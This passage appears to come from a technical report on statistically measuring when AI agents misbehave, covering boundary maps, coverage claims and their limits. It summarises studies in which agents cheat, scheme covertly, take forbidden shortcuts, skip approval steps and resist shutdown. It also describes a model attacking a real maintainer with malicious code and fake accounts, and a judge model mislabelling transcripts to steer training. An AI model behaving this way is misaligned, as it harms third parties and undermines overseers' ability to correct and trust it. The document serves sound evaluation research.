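This relies on the agents staying in the same order, and sometimes they don't. Kimi K3 cheated more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the auditor's notice (95% of runs against 67%) but less often with it (43% against 63%). In *History Anchors*, Sonnet 4.6 made fewer harmful choices than GPT-5.4 nano under neutral instructions, but 14 times as many when one sentence was added. A company that used a single map to choose the safer of two agents could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

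Before reusing an old map, a tester should therefore test some settings far from the old boundary on both sides. If the previously safest settings are still clearly safer than the previously worst ones, estimating a single shift is a reasonable shortcut. Otherwise, the tester has to map the boundary again.

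## What the boundary depends on, and whether it can be explained

A map of unsafe rates is reliable only near the settings the tester tried. An explanation of the boundary also predicts what will happen at settings nobody has run. For example, if someone claims that a bigger fine lets managers set tougher targets, others can test that claim in a new part of the space.

### Odds ratios and exchange rates

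The simplest explanation is the fitted formula itself. The purchasing agent's formula is 0.8(x − 6) − 4y, where x is the target, y is the fine, and 0.8 and −4 are logistic coefficients. Raising the target by one unit multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.2, and raising the fine by one unit multiplies them by about 1/55. These factors are called odds ratios, and each is e raised to the power of the coefficient.

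An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates when harm is rare, but the two can differ widely when harm is common. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, a rate of 50% to 67%, and a rate of 90% to 95%.

Dividing the fine's coefficient by the target's gives an exchange rate of 4/0.8 = 5, so the largest fine offsets five percentage points on the target. This is also the slope of the boundary, x ≈ 3.25 + 5y. The formula can be checked by counting breaches, without statistics. It predicts the same unsafe rate, 23%, for a target of 4.5 with no fine and a target of 7 with half the largest fine. If 100 runs at each setting gave 23 breaches at one and 60 at the other, the formula would be wrong.

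The edge is straight because the model is additive, meaning each parameter's contribution to the log-odds doesn't depend on the value of the other. Along the edge, a given increase in the fine therefore always corresponds to the same increase in the target.

### How one interaction bends the edge

Fines might deter less when the target is harder to reach. A modeler can represent this with an interaction term, which multiplies the two parameters together:

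0.8(x − 6) − 4y + 0.4(x − 2)y.

At a target of 2 the new term is zero, and the largest fine still divides the odds of a breach by 55. At a target of 6 it divides them by 11, and at 10 by only 2.2. Setting the expression equal to −2.2 gives the new boundary:

x ≈ (2.6 + 4.8y) / (0.8 + 0.4y).

| Fine | Boundary without the interaction | Boundary with it |
|---|---|---|
| None (y = 0) | 3.25 | 3.25 |
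| Half (y = 0.5) | 5.75 | 5.00 |
| Full (y = 1) | 8.25 | 6.17 |

The edge now curves, and each increase in the fine buys less than the one before.

A tester who starts from a target of 2 with no fine and changes one parameter at a time can't distinguish this agent from the original one, because the two behave identically in all of those tests. The agents differ when both parameters are high. With a target of 8 and the largest fine, the unsafe rate is 8.3% under the original formula and 50% for the new agent.

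Varying both parameters together avoids most of this error, even if the tester leaves the interaction out of the model. Across all targets from 0 to 10 and all fines, the additive formula closest to the new agent's log-odds is x − 2.8y − 5.8. It puts the boundary at about 3.6 + 2.8y, never more than 0.4 points above the true curve. The choice of settings therefore caused more of the error than the missing interaction term did. This helps testers with many parameters, because 12 parameters form 66 pairs and few testers could estimate an interaction for every pair.

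Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The original formula has no interaction, but it appears to have a strong one when effects are measured in percentage points, because the largest fine cuts the unsafe rate by 75 points at a target of 8 and by 4 points at a target of 2.

### Which parameter matters most

A coefficient gives the effect of one unit, but a unit of fine and a unit of target aren't comparable. Variance-based sensitivity indices instead measure how much of the variation in an outcome comes from each parameter. If f is the log-odds of harm, the first-order index of the target is

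S = Var(E[f | x]) / Var(f).

The top line is the variance left when the tester averages over everything except the target. If all targets from 0 to 10 and all fines are equally likely, the target contributes 0.8² × 10²/12 ≈ 5.33 to the variance and the fine contributes 4²/12 ≈ 1.33, so the target accounts for 80% of the total and the fine for 20%.

If the company caps targets at 5, the target's contribution falls to 1.33 and the split becomes 50–50, even though the agent hasn't changed. The claim that the target matters four times as much as the fine therefore depends on both the agent and the ranges tested.

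A parameter's total index also includes every interaction involving that parameter. For the agent with the curved boundary, the interaction accounts for only about 1.2% of the variance in log-odds, so an additive formula fitted to the whole space does well.

### Rules short enough to follow

Managers may prefer a rule they can apply without a formula, such as a shallow decision tree, which consists of a few yes-or-no questions, each about one parameter. For the original purchasing agent, one such rule allows targets up to 3.25, or up to 5.75 if the fine is at least half the largest fine. It allows no unsafe settings and 78% of the safe ones. Dividing the fine into four bands instead of two would raise that share to 89%.

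The rule rejects some safe settings because it approximates a sloping edge with steps, which were designed to stay inside the safe region. Software that learns a tree from data usually minimizes the total number of errors, so some of its steps will cross the edge unless the tester penalizes allowing an unsafe setting more than rejecting a safe one.

### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applied logistic coefficients to 628,653 runs of 23 models. They registered their main questions before collecting the data. Six of their 12 factors were "strategic", meaning that they affect whether misbehaving would serve the AI's goals:

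- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the AI
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

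The software drew each factor's value at random and independently for every run. The model for the log-odds of misbehavior was

b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a baseline and each c assigns a separate number to every value of its factor.

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by how much each improved the model's fit, measured by log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed results). For example, if the strategic factors alone improve it by 60, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, then the strategic factors add 60 when they enter first and 50 when they enter last. The average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is 55, so the strategic factors account for 55% of the total improvement.

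Among the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. The largest individual effects also came from factors in both groups, namely stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misbehavior and instructions about independence. When stated goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehavior 92% of the time, while the effect of oversight was much less consistent.

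The even split depends on the values tested, just as the 80–20 split did for the purchasing agent. For example, 89% of the runs included a stated goal, which limited how much of the variation that factor could explain. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural choice of values and that it's unclear whether a half should count as high or low.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. More irrelevant material increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's.

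### What the additive formula missed

For a few combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran the same settings 30 times to estimate how much of the behavior any formula could predict. A logistic model with extra scenario-specific factors captured about half of that predictable part on average, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. Interactions between factors may account for some of the gap, but the researchers ran only one exploratory test for them, which found nothing significant.

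More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this came from the scenario about buying computer chips, where Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The judge counted that as misbehavior. When the researchers excluded four scenarios in which misbehavior was debatable, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, and the strategic share fell for those models too.

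The researchers had also adjusted the scenarios until misbehavior appeared, which the next section discusses. Some models also suspected they were being tested, and Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion in 30% of the runs checked for it.

### Relative effects and absolute rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should study how misbehavior changes with the situation rather than how often it occurs. If researchers tune a scenario until a model resists shutdown, the model may have a tendency toward self-preservation, or the tuning may have found a prompt that could make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown and keeping the rest of the scenario the same helps distinguish between the two explanations.

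If a new model interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessor, it might care less about its survival, or it might be more reluctant to interfere with anything humans have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the threat isn't a shutdown. Comparing cases where interference would work with cases where it wouldn't tests the first explanation directly.

This is a good argument for studying causes, but relative effects alone can't place a boundary. The coefficients determine its direction but its position depends on the baseline b, so a company setting limits for its agent needs to know both. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 1% rate to about 2%, still well within a 10% tolerance, but raises a 6% rate to about 11%, which exceeds it.

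### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager tried to explain choices with two quantities that they measured separately. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose, for every pair of their 14 goals, and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each goal a score u such that

P(losing goal i is worse than losing goal j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

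Harms were scored for severity in the same way. The scores reproduced the direction of 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms.

None of these comparisons paired a goal with a harm. The researchers could therefore test whether the scores predicted the choices in the 252 conflicts described earlier. The formula for the log-odds of choosing harm was

d ≈ α + β₁ × importance − β₂ × severity.

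They fitted it to some of the conflicts and measured how much of the variation it explained in the rest.

| Formula | Held-out variation explained |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23% |
| Harm severity only | 30% |
| Importance and severity, added | 56% |
| The same, plus their product | 59% |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 81% |
| The same, plus a flexible interaction | 89% |

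The formula in the third row does impressively well for one with only three fitted numbers. It did almost as well, at 54%, when the researchers fitted it without any of the conflicts involving one of the goals and then used it to predict those conflicts. Adding the product of importance and severity to the formula improved it little, so an important goal raised the log-odds of harm by about the same amount whether the harm was mild or severe.

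The jump from 56% to 81% shows that most of what the scores missed is still additive. Some goals and harms have a consistent effect on the choice that their measured importance or severity doesn't account for. But the formula behind the 81% explains the choices less well, because it has 31 numbers and can't predict anything about a new goal until it has been fitted to conflicts involving that goal.

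Allowing a separate shift for each category of harm, such as deception or coercion, raised the explained variation only to 59%. The predictions should have improved noticeably if safety training had made certain kinds of harm taboo, so that no goal would justify them. These results come from one chat model answering with a single letter, and the large effect of fictional context described earlier shows that the baseline, at least, doesn't carry over to other formats.

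### Goals, pressure and the judge's definition

In some experiments, stated goals also strongly affect how agents behave. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models in 400 simulated workplaces, where each agent had an ordinary task it could complete honestly. The study measured scheming, defined as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal.

With no long-term goal and no pressure, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding pressure, such as a threat of replacement, raised the rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised it to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures.

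The comparison exaggerates the effect of goals. In one example, the agent's prompt includes a long-term goal to "establish persistent access" and make others depend on the agent. The judge treats pursuit of such a goal as evidence of misalignment, so an agent that follows its instructions already meets one of the two conditions for scheming. The other is acting or planning covertly. The researchers also selected scenarios using versions with a long-term goal and a hint, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed.

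The judge's false alarms are another concern. Measured against human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it caught every case of scheming. This is possible only if the judge labeled every run in the human-checked sample as scheming, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The sample therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize an innocent run, and some of the 22% to 32% baseline could be false alarms.

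Telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, raised scheming by about five points in each of the three closed models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that monitoring may make the agent more strategic. With 400 scenarios, a five-point change in one model could be due to chance, although scheming rose in all three.

### Useful shortcuts and stated stakes

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) put less of the incentive in the prompt and more in the working environment. Their seven tasks are set in a simulated computer system with files, policies and tools. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers labeled each run by applying a fixed rule to the state of the system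 afterward, and corrected two labels by hand.

Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, giving 210 runs per version. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The table shows seven of the versions, with counts calculated from the reported differences.

| Version | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|
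| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Stakes described as critical | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect by far, with an odds ratio of about 11. The 95% interval is about 4 to 31, assuming the runs are independent. Describing the stakes as critical had no measured effect, but four cases on each side are too few to rule one out, and the interval for that odds ratio is about 0.25 to 4.

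The result fits the order in which the agents acted. The researchers judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts taken to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The result also makes it more likely that the safe tool's constant errors, rather than the pressure messages, caused some of the failures in PropensityBench. The purchasing agent's official route is blocked at every target above 0, because no lawful supplier can meet such a target.

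An agent that can't finish its task honestly can still stop and report the problem. In a small follow-up on three tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18, and so did a reminder of the policy.

### Removing a rule and restoring it

Reminders matter because an agent can lose track of its limits. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the harness often replaces older text with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that summary omits the agent's limits. The agents had legitimate tasks that they could complete by permitted means, and a violation counted only if it changed something in the simulated environment.

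A first experiment combined three factors in all eight possible ways, with five models and six kinds of work. The factors were pressure, whether the summary omitted the rules, and whether a forbidden action was available. Averaged over pressure, the violation rates were:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

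Ying and colleagues describe this as a strong interaction between missing rules and opportunity. But the zeros in the first column follow from the setup, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist. The informative comparison is in the second column, where omitting the rules multiplied the odds of a violation by about 12.

The same zeros lower the average effect of pressure, which raised the violation rate by only 3.2 points across all the runs. Half of those runs had no forbidden action available. When one was available and the rules were missing, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

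The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of work, with high pressure and a forbidden action available throughout. Agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none of 250 runs when the researchers restored the original rules and kept everything else the same. In four of the ten kinds of work, a summary that kept the rules also produced no violations in 100 runs, so summarizing itself wasn't the problem. However, the 9.3% violation rate in the first experiment shows that keeping the rules wasn't always enough.

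In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to return a live service to an earlier version, then wait for approval. When its summary left out the approval requirement, it went ahead in every run. An employee who had never heard of the requirement might have done the same. The experiment gives strong evidence that missing rules cause violations, but it doesn't show that the agents were willing to break rules they knew about.

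### When the missing fact makes no difference

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a contrasting case from July 2026. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

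AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This counts against the innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have believed the statement. The replay also tested a fact about the victim, whereas the summaries tested a rule about what the agent was allowed to do. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be specific to tests.

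### Cause, preference or summary

A coefficient measures a causal effect when the tester sets the parameter independently of everything else that could affect the outcome. *Propensity Inference* does this with random assignment, and *The Missing Boundary* uses matched pairs. But a single named parameter may change several things at once, as in the toxic proactivity study. In some of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, "goal conflict" consists of several paragraphs of workplace messages about a change of company strategy, and their length or tone could have contributed to the effect.

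To show that an agent has a preference, the tester also needs evidence that the agent responds to what an action would achieve. The two studies that tested this most directly seem to disagree. *Propensity Inference* found that whether misbehavior would work made little difference, and takes this as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences. In *Instrumental Choices*, making a permitted shortcut useless cut its use from 17 runs to 1.

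The designs may explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their hints about whether an action would work were often subtle, so the models may have missed them. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut either helped with the assigned task or didn't. That comparison also involved only permitted shortcuts, so it shows that agents seldom take pointless actions, but not that they value success above the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't reveal the models' motives.

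Jaipersaud and Creager's scores are closer to evidence of a preference, because they predicted choices that weren't used to measure them. But the researchers didn't vary importance on its own, since the goals also differ in other ways, including who would suffer if the model lost them. Jaipersaud and Creager also cite earlier work in which preferences inferred from forced choices didn't act as incentives in realistic writing tasks.

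A tidy rule may summarize only one template. In *Propensity Inference*, the scenario about computer chips and one about choosing which messages an executive sees have similar themes and structures. Yet the strategic share of the explained behavior was extremely different between them, so a rule fitted to either would have been a poor guide to the other.

A tester can check whether a formula carries over to a new template by leaving that template out of the fitting, predicting its results and then running it. Suppose the purchasing formula was fitted to orders for steel parts and is then tried on cleaning contracts, where the unlawful way to save money is to underpay staff. The formula predicts a 23% unsafe rate both for a target of 4.5 with no fine and for a target of 7 with half the largest fine. If both rates come out near 40%, the baseline has changed but the exchange rate between fines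 and targets still holds. If they come out at 10% and 60%, the exchange rate for steel parts does not hold for cleaning contracts.

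## How far a coverage claim can be trusted

A coverage claim is about how much of the parameter space a tester has tried or shown to be safe. "We covered 95% of conditions" can mean at least four things, and runs that support one of them may be no evidence for the others.

### Four meanings of coverage

The easiest coverage figure to report is the share of cells visited. The tester divides the space into a grid and counts the cells with at least one run. Another figure is the volume classified as safe, which is the share of the space where the surrogate model estimates an unsafe rate within the tolerance. Coverage can also mean the probability of harm under expected use, which weights each setting by how often it is expected to come up, or the worst case, which is the highest unsafe rate anywhere in the space.

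For the purchasing agent, with targets from 0 to 10 and fines from 0 to 1, every statement in this table is true:

| Meaning | A true statement | What is also true |
|---|---|---|
| Cells visited | One run at each of the 15 settings in the first table of rates visits 100% of the cells | At a target of 6 with no fine, that run looks clean half the time |
| Volume classified as safe | A perfect map classes 57.5% of the space as safe | If every order has a target of 5 and no fine, the agent breaks the law in 31% of runs |
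| Expected use | If managers never go beyond a target of 2, the unsafe rate is at most 3.9% | 42.5% of the space is unsafe |
| Worst case | The highest unsafe rate is 96% | The company may never use that setting |

A proof that no setting exceeds the tolerance would be an exception, because it would also determine the volume and cap the rate under any pattern of use. But agent testers normally have only the worst setting their search found, and none of the other three follows from it.

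### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from the agent's expected workload, makes one fresh run of each and sees no harm. If the average unsafe rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the average rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs the limit is close to 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The Wilson interval used earlier is two-sided and slightly more cautious, with an upper end of 1.3% for 300 clean runs.

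An average unsafe rate of 1% could mean that every order carries a 1% risk of a breach, or that one order in a hundred always ends in one. The average still puts a loose limit on the size of the unsafe region. If more than a tenth of orders had an unsafe rate above 10%, the average would be above 1%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs were ten repeats of 30 tasks, and every repeat of a task gave the same result, they would amount to only 30 observations and the limit would rise from 1% to 9.5%. Judge errors matter less here, since a judge that misses a fifth of harmful runs raises the limit only to about 1.2%.

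### How fast the space outgrows the runs

Six parameters with five levels each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so testing each one 20 times takes 312,500 runs. Even if every run were clean, this wouldn't show that every combination is within a 10% tolerance, because at 95% confidence a combination with 20 clean runs could still have an unsafe rate of up to 14%. Showing that a single combination is within tolerance takes 29 clean runs. Showing it for all 15,625, with 95% confidence in the whole set, takes 121 clean runs at each, or about 1.9 million in total.

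A tester can report much higher coverage by counting pairs of parameter levels instead of full combinations. With six parameters at five levels each, a carefully chosen set of 25 settings includes every pair of levels for any two parameters. That is 100% coverage of pairs, but only 0.16% of the 15,625 full combinations. Such a set tries every deadline with every fine, but it will miss most failures that occur only with a particular combination of deadline, fine and wording.

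Random draws don't solve the problem either. A region that fills 0.1% of the space escapes 1,000 uniform draws with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If runs inside the region end in harm only 30% of the time, the chance of seeing no harm there rises to (1 − 0.001 × 0.3)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 10,000 runs. A region this small can still include a wide range of settings. With six parameters, a region that spans 32% of each parameter's range fills only 0.32⁶, or about 0.1%, of the space.

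### What an (ε, δ) guarantee promises

A Gaussian process gets around this arithmetic by assuming that untested settings resemble tested ones nearby. Its guarantees depend on that assumption.

The stopping rule by Ishibashi and colleagues, described earlier, guarantees a probability of at least δ that all its verdicts are simultaneously correct. They set δ to 99%, though in many other papers δ is the probability of failure. The other parameter, ε, is the margin within which a setting counts as too close to call.

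This is stronger than a separate 95% interval for each setting. But the guarantee covers only the settings on the candidate list, not those between them. A wide margin also makes it easy to meet, since more settings count as too close to call. Most importantly, the 99% is a probability calculated by the Gaussian process. It holds in the real world only if the kernel is right, the noise is known, the function is smooth and stays fixed during the search, and the judge is correct.

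### When the premises fail

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured how often safety guarantees fail when their inputs are guesses. It studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting while testing only settings that its Gaussian process model classes as safe. Users commonly set the model's confidence interval at two standard deviations either side of the mean instead of calculating it from theory. On one test function, SafeOpt with this shortcut tested an unsafe point in 2,862 of 10,000 attempts, but it never did so with intervals calculated from theory.

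The theoretical calculation needs an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that grows with how large and how wiggly the function is. With a limit of 2.5 instead of the true 10, SafeOpt failed 1,338 times, although the guarantee allowed about 100 failures. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable limit from what they normally know about a system. Testers of language-model agents know even less about the function they are measuring.

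The length scale raises the same difficulty. According to *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), such values are seldom accurate in practice. Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimated theirs after every test, so the stated confidence assumes that the latest estimates are correct.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) offers a partial remedy by adjusting how cautious the search is as results come in. The method kept the share of unsafe tests below its target even when the kernel's bandwidth was wrong by a factor of almost nine, while SafeOpt broke its safety requirement. This guarantee limits how often the search tests unsafe settings, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the finished map.

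Ishibashi and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, so labels that are either harmful or acceptable need a logistic or probit link instead. No link can correct for runs that influence one another. If 20 runs share a memory and carry only as much information as five independent runs, a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be half as wide as it should be.

Betti and colleagues note that level-set methods based on Gaussian processes need a function that is at least continuous. Even when the function is continuous, these methods can miss a feature narrower than the length scale. For example, Gemini 3 Flash complied fully at both ends of the range of fines but not at the smallest nonzero fine, which was a third of the largest.

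Suppose a tester had checked only the two ends and measured log-odds of −4 at each, with a noise variance of 0.5. With the prior from the earlier example and a length scale equal to the whole range of fines, the 95% interval at the smallest fine would reach up to an unsafe rate of only about 6%. The model would therefore classify that setting as safe, even though the measured rate of violations there was 66%.

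Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a limit L on how fast the function can change. If the measured log-odds at one setting are v and the error is at most E, every setting within a distance of

(h − v − E) / L

is safe. For the purchasing agent with no fine, a measurement of −4.8 at a target of 0, with E = 0.6 and L = 0.8, clears targets up to 2.5. People can at least argue about whether 0.8 is plausible. But engineers take such limits from physics or detailed simulations, and nothing comparable limits how abruptly an agent's behavior can change. The error in a batch of agent runs has no hard limit either.

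A coverage claim assumes a fixed function, but a model update replaces the function that the tester was measuring. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that safety probabilities for an agent need new estimates from new runs after every such update. They also say that standard statistical bounds don't apply directly to agents, partly because each step of a run depends on earlier steps and partly because the same instruction can lead to different plans.

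The first reason rules out counting 50 steps of one run as 50 observations. The second is weaker, because different outcomes can still be independent draws from the same distribution. Whole runs that each start fresh come much closer to meeting the usual assumptions.

Every formula so far treats the judge's labels as correct, or their error rates as known. Lynch and colleagues found that a judge's errors can depend on what it expects people to do with its labels. They asked judges whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an operator's instruction in 18 transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no.

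When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such behavior out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" labels would count against the behavior. A stricter definition of compliance cut the original 85.6% to 6.7%, but the judge then returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls. Under the original wording, the four judges from other developers in the report's comparison gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls. But the transcripts involved subjects that Claude models often object to, so the comparison doesn't rank judges in general. More runs can't average out an error like this, and the Gaussian process would reproduce the judge's mistakes in its map.

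### When ProEval's bound says anything

Huang and colleagues prove an error bound for ProEval's estimate of an average failure rate. ProEval learns its prior from N earlier models. For M questions, of which the new model has answered t, the bound is

√(4M·c / ((N − t − 2)·δ)) × √(κ + σ²),

with c = t + 1 + 2√(t·ln(4M/δ)) + 2·ln(4M/δ) − 2/N. Here κ is a limit on the prior variance, σ² is the noise variance, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

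Huang and colleagues state that the bound is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. N must also be much larger than t. With 1,000 questions, ten answers, δ = 5% and a total variance of 0.25, N must exceed about 1.1 million before the bound drops below 1. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative because any two failure rates differ by at most 1.

They suggest that a developer with many training checkpoints may have more models than questions. But with 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, the bound would be about 33. Even a tight bound would limit only the gap between ProEval's estimate and the one it would make with the true prior. The bound also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. The case for ProEval therefore rests on its measured errors, which were usually small but came from models and benchmarks that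 may not resemble a new agent.

### Checking a map on settings the search didn't choose

A more direct test is to run the agent at randomly chosen settings, keep those runs out of the data used to fit the map, and compare the results with the map's predictions.

Suppose a map of the purchasing agent puts the boundary two percentage points too high for every fine. The tester runs the agent once at each of 300 random settings in the region marked safe on the map. The map predicts about five breaches, but the agent will commit about 21. Although 21 in 300 is only 7%, which is within the 10% tolerance, it is far enough above the prediction to be a clear warning that the map is wrong.

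Conformal prediction turns held-out results into a formal guarantee. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the common "split" version. The tester fits any model to one part of the data and scores how badly it predicts each case in a separate calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the tester takes the 95th smallest score and includes in each new prediction every outcome whose score would be no higher than that. The true outcome falls within the prediction at least 95% of the time, whatever the model.

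The coverage claim requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and future cases carries no information. Runs that a search placed near the boundary aren't exchangeable with runs from ordinary use. The tester also has to choose the 95% coverage level before seeing the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares choosing it afterward to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant.

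The 95% is an average over settings, so errors can cluster near the boundary, where behavior changes. Also, if each case is a single run, the method predicts a label rather than an unsafe rate. For example, at a setting where 10% of runs are unsafe, a prediction of "acceptable" is right 90% of the time.

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) combined conformal prediction with an adaptive search to map the states from which a simulated racing drone could safely overtake another. The search chose states near the estimated boundary, while a separate random set of about 100 labeled states measured how well the search rule predicted the map's errors. The search stopped when the corrected rule predicted little error anywhere in a large random pool of states.

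The resulting guarantee limited the chance of misclassifying a new random state to about 10% with two varying dimensions, 17% with three and 21% with four, at a confidence level of at least 90% or very close to it. Most of that increase came from looser settings, which the researchers chose to reduce the number of samples the search needed. An older method without an adaptive search reached bounds of 0.3% to 1.5%, but it used many more samples and its bounds covered only unsafe states that were wrongly included.

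Choosing states at random gave a less accurate map than choosing them near the boundary but about the same guarantee, so a more accurate map does not necessarily bring a better guarantee. The simulator always gave the same result for the same state, but an agent may not, so the method would need further work before a tester could apply it to single agent runs.

### Correcting an average for adaptive sampling

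The raw failure rate from a boundary search depends mostly on which cases the search tested. *Active Testing* (2021) shows how to recover an unbiased average by weighting each result according to how likely the search was to select that case. It uses the LURE estimator, which *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced.

Suppose the tester has a pool of N tasks and will test M of them. If the search chose the m-th task with probability q, its result gets the weight

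v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1).

With 1,000 tasks and 100 tests, the first task tested has a weight of 1 if it was chosen uniformly at random. The weight is 0.19 if the search was ten times as likely to choose that task as uniform sampling would be, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that this estimate can also be more precise than one from random sampling if the search favors tasks in proportion to their likely harm.

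The straddle rule and LSE don't qualify as they stand, because they always pick the top-scoring setting and give every other setting zero probability. If each choice has a one-in-ten chance of being made at random from the remaining pool and otherwise follows the rule, no weight can exceed 10. The settings the rule picks then get weights of 0.1 or less, so the estimate depends mainly on the tenth of choices made at random. A search rule that spreads its probabilities more evenly would waste fewer tests.

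*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that poor weights from early in the search stay in the calculation and can make the final estimate much noisier. The correction works only for an average, so it can't show that the map is right. The average describes expected use only if the pool is representative of that use.

### Scenarios tuned until they fail

Selection can also happen before the search begins, when researchers write the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their first versions, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which the same process both selects a result and seems to confirm it.

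In one example, researchers adjust a scenario in which someone threatens to shut the model down until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. But they selected the version with the threat because it scored high for misbehavior, so almost any change would probably lower the score. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model acts to preserve itself.

Chance alone can make it look as if removing a threat reduces harmful behavior. Suppose 20 versions of a scenario all have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the researchers run each version 20 times. The version with the most harmful runs will have almost five on average, or 24%. If the researchers remove the threat from that version and run it another 20 times, they should expect two harmful runs, even if the threat has no effect.

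Rerunning the selected version with the threat still in place would expose this kind of error. It wouldn't help if the tuning had found wording that really does provoke misbehavior, but only together with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on randomly sampled settings of all their factors and kept revisions that raised the average. They also chose the models for these tests at random, so the scenarios wouldn't fit one model especially well.

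They believe this makes their comparisons between factors sound, but the scenarios still aren't typical of real use, because they were optimized to produce misbehavior. A boundary measured in such a scenario may correctly show how a fine or a deadline changes behavior, but its position is weak evidence about the company's ordinary tasks.

The warning applies even more strongly to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, where Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures. After finding one, they ran the scenario 20 times with each model. They write that 20 runs are enough to show that a behavior recurs, but not to rank models by how often it occurs.

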